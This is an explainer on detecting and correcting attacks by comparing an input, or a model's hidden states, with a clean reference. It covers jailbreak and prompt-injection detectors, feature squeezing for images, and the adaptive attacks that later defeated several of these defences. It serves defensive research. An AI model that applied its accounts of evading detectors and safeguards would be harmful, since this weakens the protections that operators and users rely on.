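# Using a clean reference input to detect and correct drift in a model's hidden states

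## What does it mean to check an input against a clean reference?

Checking an input against a clean reference is a method for detecting, and sometimes undoing, attacks on neural networks. The defender runs the network on both the suspicious input and a cleaned, simplified or reworded version of it, called the reference input, and measures how much the two runs differ. Some defences compare only the network's answers, while others compare the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. A few of the latter then change those numbers to bring the suspicious run closer to the clean one.

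An early version, for image classifiers, dates from 2017. Researchers have since applied the idea to chat models, to models that take both images and text, and to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a web browser.

### Layers and hidden states

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it using settings learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list at a given layer is called the network's hidden state, or activation, at that layer.

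Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most use a design called the transformer. A transformer has one hidden state per token at every layer, often a list of several thousand numbers. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) describe early layers as representing local patterns of syntax and deeper layers as representing meaning and task. Late in the network, a token's hidden state reflects much more than the token itself, because it also carries what the model has computed from the text before it.

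A transformer layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(hₖ₋₁)

where hₖ is the hidden state after layer k and Fₖ is the calculation in that layer. The final state is therefore the starting state plus the contributions of all the layers. The usual name for this running total is the residual stream, a term that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The additive design is useful to a defender: a change that an attack causes in an early layer can persist into later ones, where the defender can measure it.

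### The attacks

An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) define it as an altered picture that gets a different label from the original and stays within a set distance of it.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a chat model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker might present the request as part of a role-play, translate it into Zulu, or append a string of apparently meaningless characters.

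Prompt injection places instructions in text that a model should treat only as data, such as an email it has to summarise. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) argue that the source of an instruction matters more than its content, so even a harmless instruction is a security failure if the model finds it in a document and carries it out.

### The general procedure

In its hidden-state form, the check has five steps:

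1. Take the input x.
2. Build a reference r = T(x), where T is some transformation, such as paraphrasing.
3. Run the same model on x and on r, and record the hidden states h(x) and h(r) at a chosen layer.
4. Compute a distance between h(x) and h(r). This is the drift.
5. Compare the drift with a threshold. If it is below the threshold, let the input pass. If it is above, block the input or correct the run by moving h(x) towards h(r).

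The most thorough correction is activation patching, which overwrites the hidden states of one run with those from another.

Xu and colleagues followed the same steps but compared outputs instead of hidden states. A classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one per label, and their system rejects an image when the list for the original differs too much from the list for a simplified copy. This output consistency check is straightforward for a classifier because its outputs always have the same form. It is harder for chat models, since two good answers to one question may share few words. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) met this difficulty in *MELON*, a defence for agents. Under attack, the two runs could produce different text but issue identical commands to the agent's tools, so *MELON* compares the commands and ignores the text.

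An output check needs no access to the inside of the model, so a company that rents a model over the internet can run one. Checking hidden states requires that access, but according to Abdelnabi and colleagues, it can provide evidence that a model has taken up an injected instruction even when the answer shows no sign of it. The defender can also read the hidden states before the model starts writing its answer.

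Large drift is usually the warning sign, but sometimes the warning sign is that the two runs are too similar. In *MELON*, the second run leaves out the user's request, so an agent that issues the same command in both runs is probably following instructions from somewhere else. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) found that small random noise moved the hidden states of attacked images less than those of clean ones.

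### A new reference for each input, or one fixed average

The procedure above builds a new reference for every input, but many hidden-state detectors use a stored one. EEG-Defender, a jailbreak detector that *SALLIE* (2026) uses as a point of comparison, computes one average of hidden states over many harmless prompts and another over many attack prompts. It scores a new prompt by how much closer its hidden states are to one average than to the other. A safety direction, which is the average difference between hidden states on safe and harmful requests, is also a fixed reference because a defender computes it once.

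With a fixed reference, each prompt needs only one run and nobody has to write a clean version. But the reference is an average over many subjects, so a prompt may be far from it just because its topic is unusual. A reference made from the prompt itself shares its topic, so more of the remaining difference should come from the attack.

Fixed references also depend heavily on the examples that go into them. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond AUROC* using MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious stored prompts. They replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with ones in the style of a single jailbreak family, SAA. On Llama-3, an open chat model from Meta, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the eleven other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, another open model, the same swap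 lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Making a reference for each input shifts this dependence to the transformation T, which may work for some attacks and fail on others.

### What a reference has to do

A usable reference keeps the input's legitimate meaning but not the attack. The defender must also be able to produce it without knowing the clean input.

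The goals of removing the attack and keeping the meaning conflict. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried paraphrasing in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, hoping that a second model would preserve an ordinary instruction but fail to reproduce an attack string exactly enough for it to work. This is plausible for a string of odd characters, but a faithful paraphrase will carry over a role-play jailbreak because the attack lies in the meaning of the words.

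*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes more of the request, replacing it with prompts on the same topic that ask, for example, for a risk analysis or a lawful alternative. This removes the harmful request but also some of the original meaning, so a harmless prompt will also differ somewhat from its own safe rewrites. Using a caption as the reference for an image has a similar drawback. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), who do this in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, note that converting images to text loses fine visual detail.

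The best reference would be the clean version of the same input. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start with clean prompts, add misleading text, and use the resulting pairs to train models. A live prompt doesn't come with a clean version, and Irpan et al. consider it impractical to recover one from arbitrary harmful prompts.

| Reference | How the defender obtains it | What the defence does with it | Example |
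|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified image | Reduce the colours or smooth the picture | Compares label probabilities | Xu and colleagues |
| Noisy copy | Add small random changes to the pixels | Compares hidden states | Xing and colleagues |
| Paraphrase | Have a second model reword the prompt | Answers the paraphrase in place of the original | Jain and colleagues |
| Safe rewrite | Put the topic into fixed, harmless templates | Compares and corrects hidden states | Lin and colleagues |
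| Caption | Have the model describe the image in words | Compares and corrects hidden states | Zou and colleagues |
| Earlier state of the conversation | Record it before the model reads outside text | Compares hidden states | Abdelnabi and colleagues |
| Run with the user's task masked | Put a neutral prompt in place of the user's request | Compares tool commands | Zhu and colleagues |
| Known clean prompt | Start from it and add misleading text | Trains the model to match it | Irpan and colleagues |

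### Measuring drift

To illustrate the measurement with hidden states of just two numbers, suppose the reference gives h(r) = (1, 0) and the suspicious input gives h(x) = (0.6, 0.8). Drawn as arrows from the origin, both have length 1.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

(1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) / (1 × 1) = 0.6

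Euclidean distance, also written L2, is the straight line between the two arrowheads:

√((1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.8)²) = √0.8 ≈ 0.89

A third measure, L∞, is the largest change in any single number, here 0.8. Attackers and defenders often use it to limit how far each pixel of an image may change.

These measures can give conflicting results. If h(x) were (2, 0), the cosine similarity would be 1, the maximum, but the L2 distance would also be 1, larger than before. Xing and colleagues express the L2 distance as a proportion of the length of the image's own hidden state.

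Other defences measure only movement along one direction, such as a safety direction. This filters out changes unrelated to safety, but it can also miss large changes. In the example, the direction (2, 1) gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 for the reference and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 for the suspicious input, so the drift along it is zero even though the points are 0.89 apart. Lin and colleagues tested a version of their defence that triggered only on the position along the safety direction. It left 6.0% of attacks unblocked and blocked 50.8% of harmless prompts. The full version, which combines three measures, left 1.6% of attacks unblocked and blocked 22.1% of harmless prompts.

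The best layer to check can also differ between defences. Zou and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell safe from unsafe text requests by their hidden states in two vision-language models, and reached about 90% accuracy at the middle layers. Lin and colleagues' defence gave the strongest protection at the last layer. At earlier layers, it blocked far fewer harmless prompts but let more attacks through.

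An input and its reference usually differ in length, so their tokens do not line up, and a method must choose which ones to compare. Many methods use the last token of the prompt, because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. Irpan and colleagues use the run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. Training was less stable when they tried to match every position.

None of these choices removes ordinary drift. A hidden state carries information about topic, wording and length as well as safety, and even a harmless rewording changes it. Random noise moves clean images too, which is why Xing and colleagues choose their threshold by looking at clean images. Zou and colleagues divide the difference between an image and its caption into a part along the safety direction and a remainder. They correct only the safety part, because the remainder holds visual content that the model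 needs for its answer.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Since harmless inputs drift too, any threshold will let some attacks through and stop some legitimate requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the defence flags or blocks, and the attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that achieve their aim. Studies measure these rates differently, so their figures are often not comparable. Jain and colleagues count an attack as successful if it accomplishes the jailbreak. Lin and colleagues count every malicious prompt whose answer the system does not block, even if the answer is useless. By that count, attacks on an undefended Llama-3 succeeded 41.6% of the time, but GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated only 25.7% of the answers operationally harmful. Lin and colleagues also include the model's own refusals in their false positive rate, so the rate is 30.3% even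 without a defence.

A common way to set the threshold is to score a collection of harmless inputs and choose a value that a set share of them, say 5%, exceed. How well the threshold works depends on the collection. Tehabsim and colleagues set a 5% threshold for MTK with 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. Across four models, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of them. A threshold based on real-user prompts brought the rate back to around 5%, but detection of some jailbreak families then fell sharply. With a stricter target of flagging 1% of harmless prompts, none of the four tested detectors that use a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over twelve families.

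Harmless prompts that resemble attacks are a particular problem. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested detectors that read only the text, and every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than 25% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose 10,000 prompts include 10 attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless prompts. It raises 9.5 correct alarms on average. It also flags 2% of the other 9,990 prompts, which is about 200. Only 9.5 of roughly 209 alarms are real, or 4.5%. In general,

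share of alarms that are real = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. If F fell to 0.1% in the example, about half the alarms would be real. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) accordingly measures detection at false positive rates as low as 0.1%.

The argument is old in computer security. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces it to a 2000 paper on intrusion detection by Stefan Axelsson. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, quantify it for agents. One of their detectors scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

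How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged requests. Blocking 200 legitimate requests to stop nine or ten attacks would be hard to justify in most products. Sending the same requests through a milder step may be acceptable if harmless ones still get a good answer. Jain and colleagues recommend paraphrasing as such a step for prompts that a detector has already flagged, because paraphrasing every prompt can degrade answers.

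### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack ignores the defence, while in an adaptive attack the attacker knows about the defence and designs the input to get past it. An attacker who knows the reference can search for a harmful input whose drift stays within the threshold.

Jain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adaptive attackers. White-box attackers know every part of the model and the defence, while gray-box attackers lack access to key parts, such as the detector or the model's parameters. For language models, they treat gray-box robustness as the practical goal and white-box robustness as an aspiration.

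Most of the detection rates above come from static attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who submits published jailbreaks and doesn't try to evade the detector, so the gaps they found appeared under fairly easy conditions. Static tests are common elsewhere too. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agents, and only one included adaptive attackers.

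## Does comparing an image with a simplified copy expose an attack?

Xu and colleagues first posted feature squeezing, the output consistency check for image classifiers, in April 2017 and presented a fuller version at a security conference in February 2018. They observed that digital pictures contain more detail than a classifier needs. A standard colour pixel can take about 16 million values, so an attacker can make many changes that nobody will see. Removing the surplus detail should erase many of those changes while keeping the object recognisable.

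### How feature squeezing works

Xu and colleagues simplified pictures in three ways, which they called squeezers:

- **Colour reduction** rounds each pixel to one of a few levels. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, reducing to i bits means multiplying by 2ⁱ − 1, rounding to a whole number and dividing by 2ⁱ − 1 again. At one bit, every pixel becomes black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5. An attacker who changes pixels by up to 0.3 then has no effect on any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8.
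- **Median smoothing** slides a small window over the picture, often 2 × 2 pixels, and replaces each pixel with the median of the window. This works well against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, because an extreme value is rarely the median.
- **Non-local smoothing** searches a wider area for patches that resemble the one around each pixel and averages them. Random differences tend to cancel out, while edges survive.

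The defender classifies the original and each squeezed copy and compares the lists of label probabilities by their L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences, label by label. It runs from 0, when the lists are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different label each time. The score of an image x is the largest distance that any squeezer s produces:

score(x) = maxₛ Σⱼ |pⱼ(x) − pⱼ(s(x))|

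where pⱼ is the probability of label j. If the score exceeds the threshold, the defender rejects the image.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier with three labels takes it for a dog:

| Version | Cat | Dog | Bird | L1 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | – |
| Colour-reduced copy | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.20 |
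| Smoothed copy | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.70 + 0.70 + 0 = 1.40 |

The score is 1.40, which is above the threshold of about 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used for small colour pictures, so they would reject this one. Colour reduction alone would have missed it. Taking the maximum means the defender doesn't have to guess which squeezer suits the attack, but it also selects the squeezer that does the most damage to a harmless picture.

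The check detects disagreement between the versions rather than wrong labels. If the model had also labeled the smoothed copy a dog, say with probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, the score would have been 0.30 and the image would have passed despite its wrong label.

### Results against static attacks

Xu and colleagues tested the method on three standard image datasets. From each, they took 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly and attacked them in nine to eleven ways. They used half of the data to set the threshold, aiming for a false positive rate below 5%, and the other half to measure performance.

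| Collection | Squeezers | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1-bit colour, median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures, 10 labels) | 5-bit colour, median, non-local | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 labels) | 5-bit colour, median, non-local | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The CIFAR-10 threshold is about 400 times the one for handwritten digits. Handwritten digits are already nearly black and white, so squeezing a clean one hardly affects the classifier's answer. Squeezing a clean colour picture often changes the answer, so the threshold has to be higher. If squeezing changes the classifier's output from 70% dog and 30% cat to 30% dog and 70% cat, the distance is only 0.8, which is too small to trigger the CIFAR-10 detector even though the label has changed.

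The averages also combine very different detection rates for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the attacks by Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest change that works. It caught only 20.8% of those by the fast gradient sign method, which is much cruder and shifts every pixel by the same amount in one step. It caught 55.0% of those by the iterative version, which takes several smaller steps. Xu and colleagues suspected that the cruder attacks escaped because they make larger changes, while the squeezers are best at erasing small ones. This turned out to be a serious weakness, because an attacker can choose to make larger changes.

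### The adaptive attack of 2017

By then, detectors of attacked images had a poor record. In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and found ways to evade them. A month later, in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one, with feature squeezing as one of their test cases.

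Their attacker knows the classifier and the squeezers, and needs an image that gets a wrong label and also scores below the threshold. The search starts from a standard attack, which looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original picture x. The second, J, is a penalty that stays high while the classifier gives the correct label, and c balances the two. An optimiser reduces the total in many small steps, each time calculating how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total.

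To get past the detector, He and colleagues ran two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and used both to guide each step of the search. Colour reduction was harder to include because a slight change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, which gives the optimiser no direction to follow. They therefore left colour reduction out of the guidance, restarted the search from different random alterations, and kept only the results that passed the complete detector. Their threshold of 0.3076 came from an early version of Xu and colleagues' work.

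He and colleagues drew 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and dropped those that the classifier already got wrong. The attack beat the combined detector on every remaining image, but it needed larger changes than against an undefended classifier. The average L2 distance rose from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.601 on CIFAR-10. The attacked CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.168, while the originals averaged 0.225. Lowering the threshold would therefore have helped little, because the detector would also have flagged many clean images.

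### The reply, and a stronger attack

Xu and colleagues responded in the 2018 version of their paper. They used code shared by He and colleagues to attack their own final MNIST detector, whose threshold was about 100 times lower. The attack now succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, and on 44% or 24% when it had to produce a particular wrong label, depending on the label.

Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack could change any single pixel by any amount. In the successful images, the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.79 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of the digits looked obviously wrong. When they capped the change at 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1% for attacks aiming for any wrong label and to zero for attacks aiming for a particular one. This test was easier on the defence because they only trimmed the changes the attack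 had already found, whereas a determined attacker would run a new search within the limit.

Finally, they proposed making the squeezers unpredictable. When they chose the cut-off between black and white at random from values around 0.5, the attack's success rate without a pixel limit fell from 68% to 17%. An attack prepared for three different cut-offs at once raised it to 46.5%, with even larger changes to the pictures.

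Another defence suggests that randomness gives limited protection. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier that randomly resizes and pads each picture. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 36% when the attack used a fixed set of resizing patterns, but fell to about 1% when they optimised the attack for its average effect over fresh random draws.

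Xu and colleagues' reply covered only MNIST because they had no version of the non-local filter that worked with the attack code. It did not address He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, where the changes to the images were much smaller.

In March 2018, Sharma and Chen tested the final detectors for both collections in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, using the same classifiers and thresholds. They strengthened ordinary attacks without building the squeezers into their search. To do this, they raised a setting called confidence, which controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed all the others. An image with a large margin tends to keep its wrong label after squeezing, so the two answers agree.

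Xu and colleagues had used a confidence of 10. At that level, counting any wrong label as a success, Carlini and Wagner's attack beat the MNIST detector on none of 100 images and the CIFAR-10 detector on 32%. At a confidence of 40, it beat the MNIST detector on 87%. On CIFAR-10, its success rate reached 96% at a confidence of 50 and 100% at 70. The iterative gradient method also beat the CIFAR-10 detector every time when allowed larger pixel changes. Its largest change to a pixel averaged 0.07, or about 18 of 255 brightness steps, and Sharma and Chen judged the visible distortion minimal.

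The detector does not reliably expose attacks on small colour pictures. Its 84.5% detection rate applied to attacks of a particular strength, and an attacker who didn't know how the detector worked could defeat it by making the attack stronger. The result for handwritten digits is less complete. The attacks that reliably beat the MNIST detector changed some pixels by far more than 0.3, and neither side searched for attacks that met both that limit and the final threshold.

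### Why reliable detection is so hard

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, later gave a general reason to be suspicious of high detection rates. Suppose a detector works perfectly for all changes up to some size ε. It accepts every clean image, and it rejects every altered image that the classifier gets wrong. A defender could use it to build a classifier that withstands any change up to ε/2:

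1. Take an image that an attacker has altered by at most ε/2.
2. Search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because the clean original is within that distance.
3. Use the label of the image found. It is within ε of the original, so if its label were wrong, the detector would have rejected it.

The search would take far too long to be practical. But because it is possible in principle, anyone who claims a robust detector is also claiming that a robust classifier can exist, and researchers have found robust classifiers very hard to build. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best existing one.

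Researchers still use feature squeezing, mostly as a baseline for newer detectors. In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared many ways of altering a picture, including rotation, mirroring and added noise, and found that none alone detected every kind of attack. Combining nine of them with a trained network improved detection considerably, but the attacks in their test targeted only the classifier. In *KoALA* (2025), feature squeezing again gave uneven results on CIFAR-10 and detected few of the Carlini and Wagner attacks, although it had detected nearly all of them in 2017. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes a version of feature squeezing with a single median filter and a threshold that allows a false positive rate of 20%.

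### Repairing the image with hidden states as a guide

A detector can only reject a suspicious image. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (December 2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues tried to repair the image so that the classifier could still label it correctly. Their denoiser is a second neural network placed in front of the classifier. It takes an attacked image x\*, estimates what the attacker added, and subtracts that estimate to produce a repaired image x̂.

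The obvious way to train a denoiser is to make the repaired image match the clean original x pixel by pixel, by minimising

‖x̂ − x‖

Liao and colleagues tried this first. Their denoiser removed more than 60% of the average pixel error from ImageNet pictures in which the attack had changed each pixel by up to 16 of 255 steps. The classifier's accuracy did not improve; it was 14.4% without the denoiser and 13.8% with it. A simpler denoiser left more than twice as much pixel error but raised accuracy to 36.7%.

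To explain this, they measured drift through the network. At each layer l, they took the difference between the hidden states for the repaired and clean images and divided it by the size of the clean hidden state:

‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

The repaired image began very close to the clean one, but the small remaining error grew from layer to layer. Liao and colleagues called this the error amplification effect. By the top of the network, the drift was almost as large as it was without the repair. Random noise did not grow as much.

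*Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in a different network. The researchers matched the hidden states of attacked digits to the nearest stored hidden states of clean ones. The nearest match had the right label for 69% of attacked digits at layer 4, but for only 23% at layer 13. For clean digits, the figure stayed above 95% throughout.

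Liao and colleagues therefore changed the training target. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the denoiser to minimise

‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖

so that the repaired image would produce the same hidden state as the clean one. In one version, l was the highest convolutional layer, the last stage that still represents features of the picture. In another, it was the layer of raw label scores, just before the classifier turns them into probabilities. The defenders create the training attacks themselves, so they have the true clean image as a reference. Once training is over, the denoiser works without it.

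The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. The attacks in the middle columns used the defended classifier, sometimes along with other models. Those in the last two columns used a different classifier that played no part in training.

| Denoiser | Clean pictures | Attack on the same classifier, up to 4/255 | Same, up to 16/255 | Attack on another classifier, up to 4/255 | Same, up to 16/255 |
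|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Trained on pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Trained on the top convolutional layer | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Trained on raw label scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The successful denoisers often produced pictures that were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked pictures were. They had removed part of the attacker's changes and added new ones that pushed the classifier towards the right answer. They also worked for labels they had not seen in training, and a denoiser trained with one classifier protected a second classifier nearly as well as a denoiser trained for the second one. A defence built on the same idea placed first among 107 teams in a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

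### What happened when attackers included the denoiser

All of these results come from static attacks. Liao and colleagues called some of these attacks white-box, but they acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the usual term, since the attacker knew the classifier but not the denoiser. Competitors at NIPS also did not know which defences they would face.

In February 2018, Uesato and colleagues reproduced the good result by attacking the classifier alone. With pixel changes of at most 2/255, the defended classifier kept 75% accuracy. When they attacked the denoiser and the classifier together, accuracy was 0%.

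Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reached the same conclusion that April, using the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released. With the change to each pixel limited to 4/255, they reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% and could make the system output any label they chose, with 100% success. They used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that calculates which change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, takes a small step in that direction, trims the result to the limit and repeats. Because the denoiser is an ordinary neural network, an attacker can run this attack on the denoiser and classifier as if they were one longer network. The denoiser had been trained to restore the hidden states of images made to fool the classifier alone, and its training included no images made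 to fool both networks together.

Athalye and Carlini also argued that resisting oblivious attackers is not a useful achievement, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker in 2017 as an extremely weak case, to show that some defences failed even there.

Asadi and colleagues moved the correction inside the network and applied it while the classifier was running. They had no clean original to compare against, so they found the most similar picture in the training data and adjusted the suspicious hidden state to match the average and feature correlations of that picture's hidden state. On MNIST, this raised accuracy under one strong attack from 4.8% to 91.0%. But they attributed the method's resistance to informed attackers to a calculation that is hard to differentiate, which blocks the usual search for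 an attack without showing that no successful attack exists. JPEG compression is also hard to differentiate, and Uesato and colleagues got around it by trying small random changes and observing their effect on the output, which reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 15% to 0%.

### Where image cleaning stands now

Later work on cleaning images has relied mainly on diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The defender adds some noise to the suspicious image to mask the attacker's changes, then has the model remove it. The best-known system, DiffPure, dates from 2022. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but later experiments found that the gains had been overestimated. *ADBM* (2024) attributes the problem to insufficient adaptive tests. An adequate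 test has to calculate gradients through the entire cleaning process and average over many random runs, which takes a lot of computation.

Some attacks now defeat standard diffusion cleaning completely. The 2025 attack DiffBreak makes broad, smooth changes that resemble natural variation in a picture, so a denoiser has trouble detecting them as noise. In *TARO* (2026), DiffPure with a newer diffusion model had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack. Two more recent cleaning methods, including the one that *TARO* introduces, had substantially higher accuracy.

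An attacker may not need to know which cleaning method a system uses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks against one diffusion cleaner and tried them on eight other methods, ranging from blurring and JPEG compression to recent diffusion systems. They used pictures that every system had classified correctly before the attack and limited changes to 4/255. On average, 80.4% of the attacks succeeded. Every system used the same classifier, and the attacker had full knowledge of it, so the success rate could be lower against a system that keeps its classifier secret. Wang and colleagues did not test detectors such as feature squeezing, and they do not expect attacks to transfer between detectors in the same way.

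## Why can an attacked image look more stable than a clean one?

Feature squeezing compares a suspicious image with a simplified one. In a newer test, the defender instead adds random noise to the image, encodes both versions and measures how far the encoding moves. The test relies on attacked and clean images reacting differently to the same noise, so the noisy copy doesn't have to be cleaner than the original.

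Most of this work uses CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption would produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, CLIP encodes it, encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible label, and picks the label whose phrase has the highest cosine similarity with the picture. This section is about the image encoder's final hidden state, known as the image's encoding.

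Xing and colleagues attacked CLIP by changing each pixel by at most 1/255, which cut its average accuracy across 16 datasets from 61.5% to 2.7%.

### False stability under weak noise

Xing and colleagues measured the drift that noise causes as a share of the encoding's length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f(x) is the encoding of image x and n is random noise within a set limit for each pixel. With limits of 1/255 and 4/255, attacked images moved less than clean ones. They named this false stability and described the attacked image as trapped in a "toxic surrounding". It was not the obvious result, since a 2021 study by Wu and colleagues had found attacked images to be more sensitive to small noise.

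Their mathematical explanation starts from an approximation for small noise:

f(x + n) ≈ f(x) + J·n

where J is a table of how strongly each number in the encoding responds to each pixel. An attack follows the direction in which the classifier's error rises fastest. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so almost none of it lies along the one that the attack used, and Xing and colleagues conclude that it barely moves the attacked image. The argument is incomplete, because random noise also has little effect along any single direction of a clean image. The average squared movement depends on the sum of the squares of all the entries in J, and they do not show that this sum is smaller for attacked images. The measurements support false stability better than the derivation does.

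Their defence treats an image as attacked if τ is below 0.2. It then searches for a further change, of at most 4/255 per pixel, that moves the encoding as far as possible from where it started. They call this a counterattack. It raised average accuracy under the 1/255 attack from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. Against attacks of up to 4/255, they used five search steps instead of two. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 20.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 56.0%, and on ImageNet it fell from 59.7% to 34.0%.

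### Strong noise reverses the order

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, repeated the measurement with increasing amounts of noise. They also found that attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones at low noise levels, but as the noise grew, attacked images came to drift much more.

The following invented figures show why this matters for a detector:

| Noise | Drift of the clean image | Drift of the attacked image |
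|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A rule that flags drift below 0.45 flags only the attacked image under weak noise and neither image under strong noise. Under strong noise, raising the threshold to 0.70, halfway between the two images' drift values, makes the rule flag only the clean image. A rule that flags high drift makes the same mistake under weak noise. Near the crossing point, the two images drift by about the same amount, so no threshold can separate them.

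Malik, Naseer and Khan found the crossover with both uniform and Gaussian noise, and attacked images also drifted more than clean ones under strong changes of colour and geometry. The crossover also appeared in two versions of CLIP, with limits on pixel changes from 1/255 to 8/255, and for attacks that targeted the image encoding instead of the label.

One proposed explanation is that clean images occupy a broad region of encodings with similar meanings, while an attack pushes an image into a small, isolated pocket outside it. Weak noise leaves the attacked image inside the pocket, so its encoding drifts little. Strong noise moves it out of the pocket, often back towards the region of clean images, and this large change in the encoding is measured as high drift.

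Their accuracy figures fit this account. On eight datasets, an attack of up to 4/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.01%. Adding random noise of up to 48/255 to every image, with no other defence, raised accuracy under attack to 60.5%. Noise of about the same size as the attack barely helped. The pockets remain a hypothesis, since the evidence consists of average distances and two-dimensional projections of the encodings.

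### Using drift to decide when to correct

Malik, Naseer and Khan use the crossover as a gate in front of existing corrections. The gate adds uniform noise of up to 24/255, which requires one extra run of the encoder, and computes

τ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x + n)‖

If τ exceeds 0.85, the system corrects the image. Otherwise, CLIP classifies it as usual.

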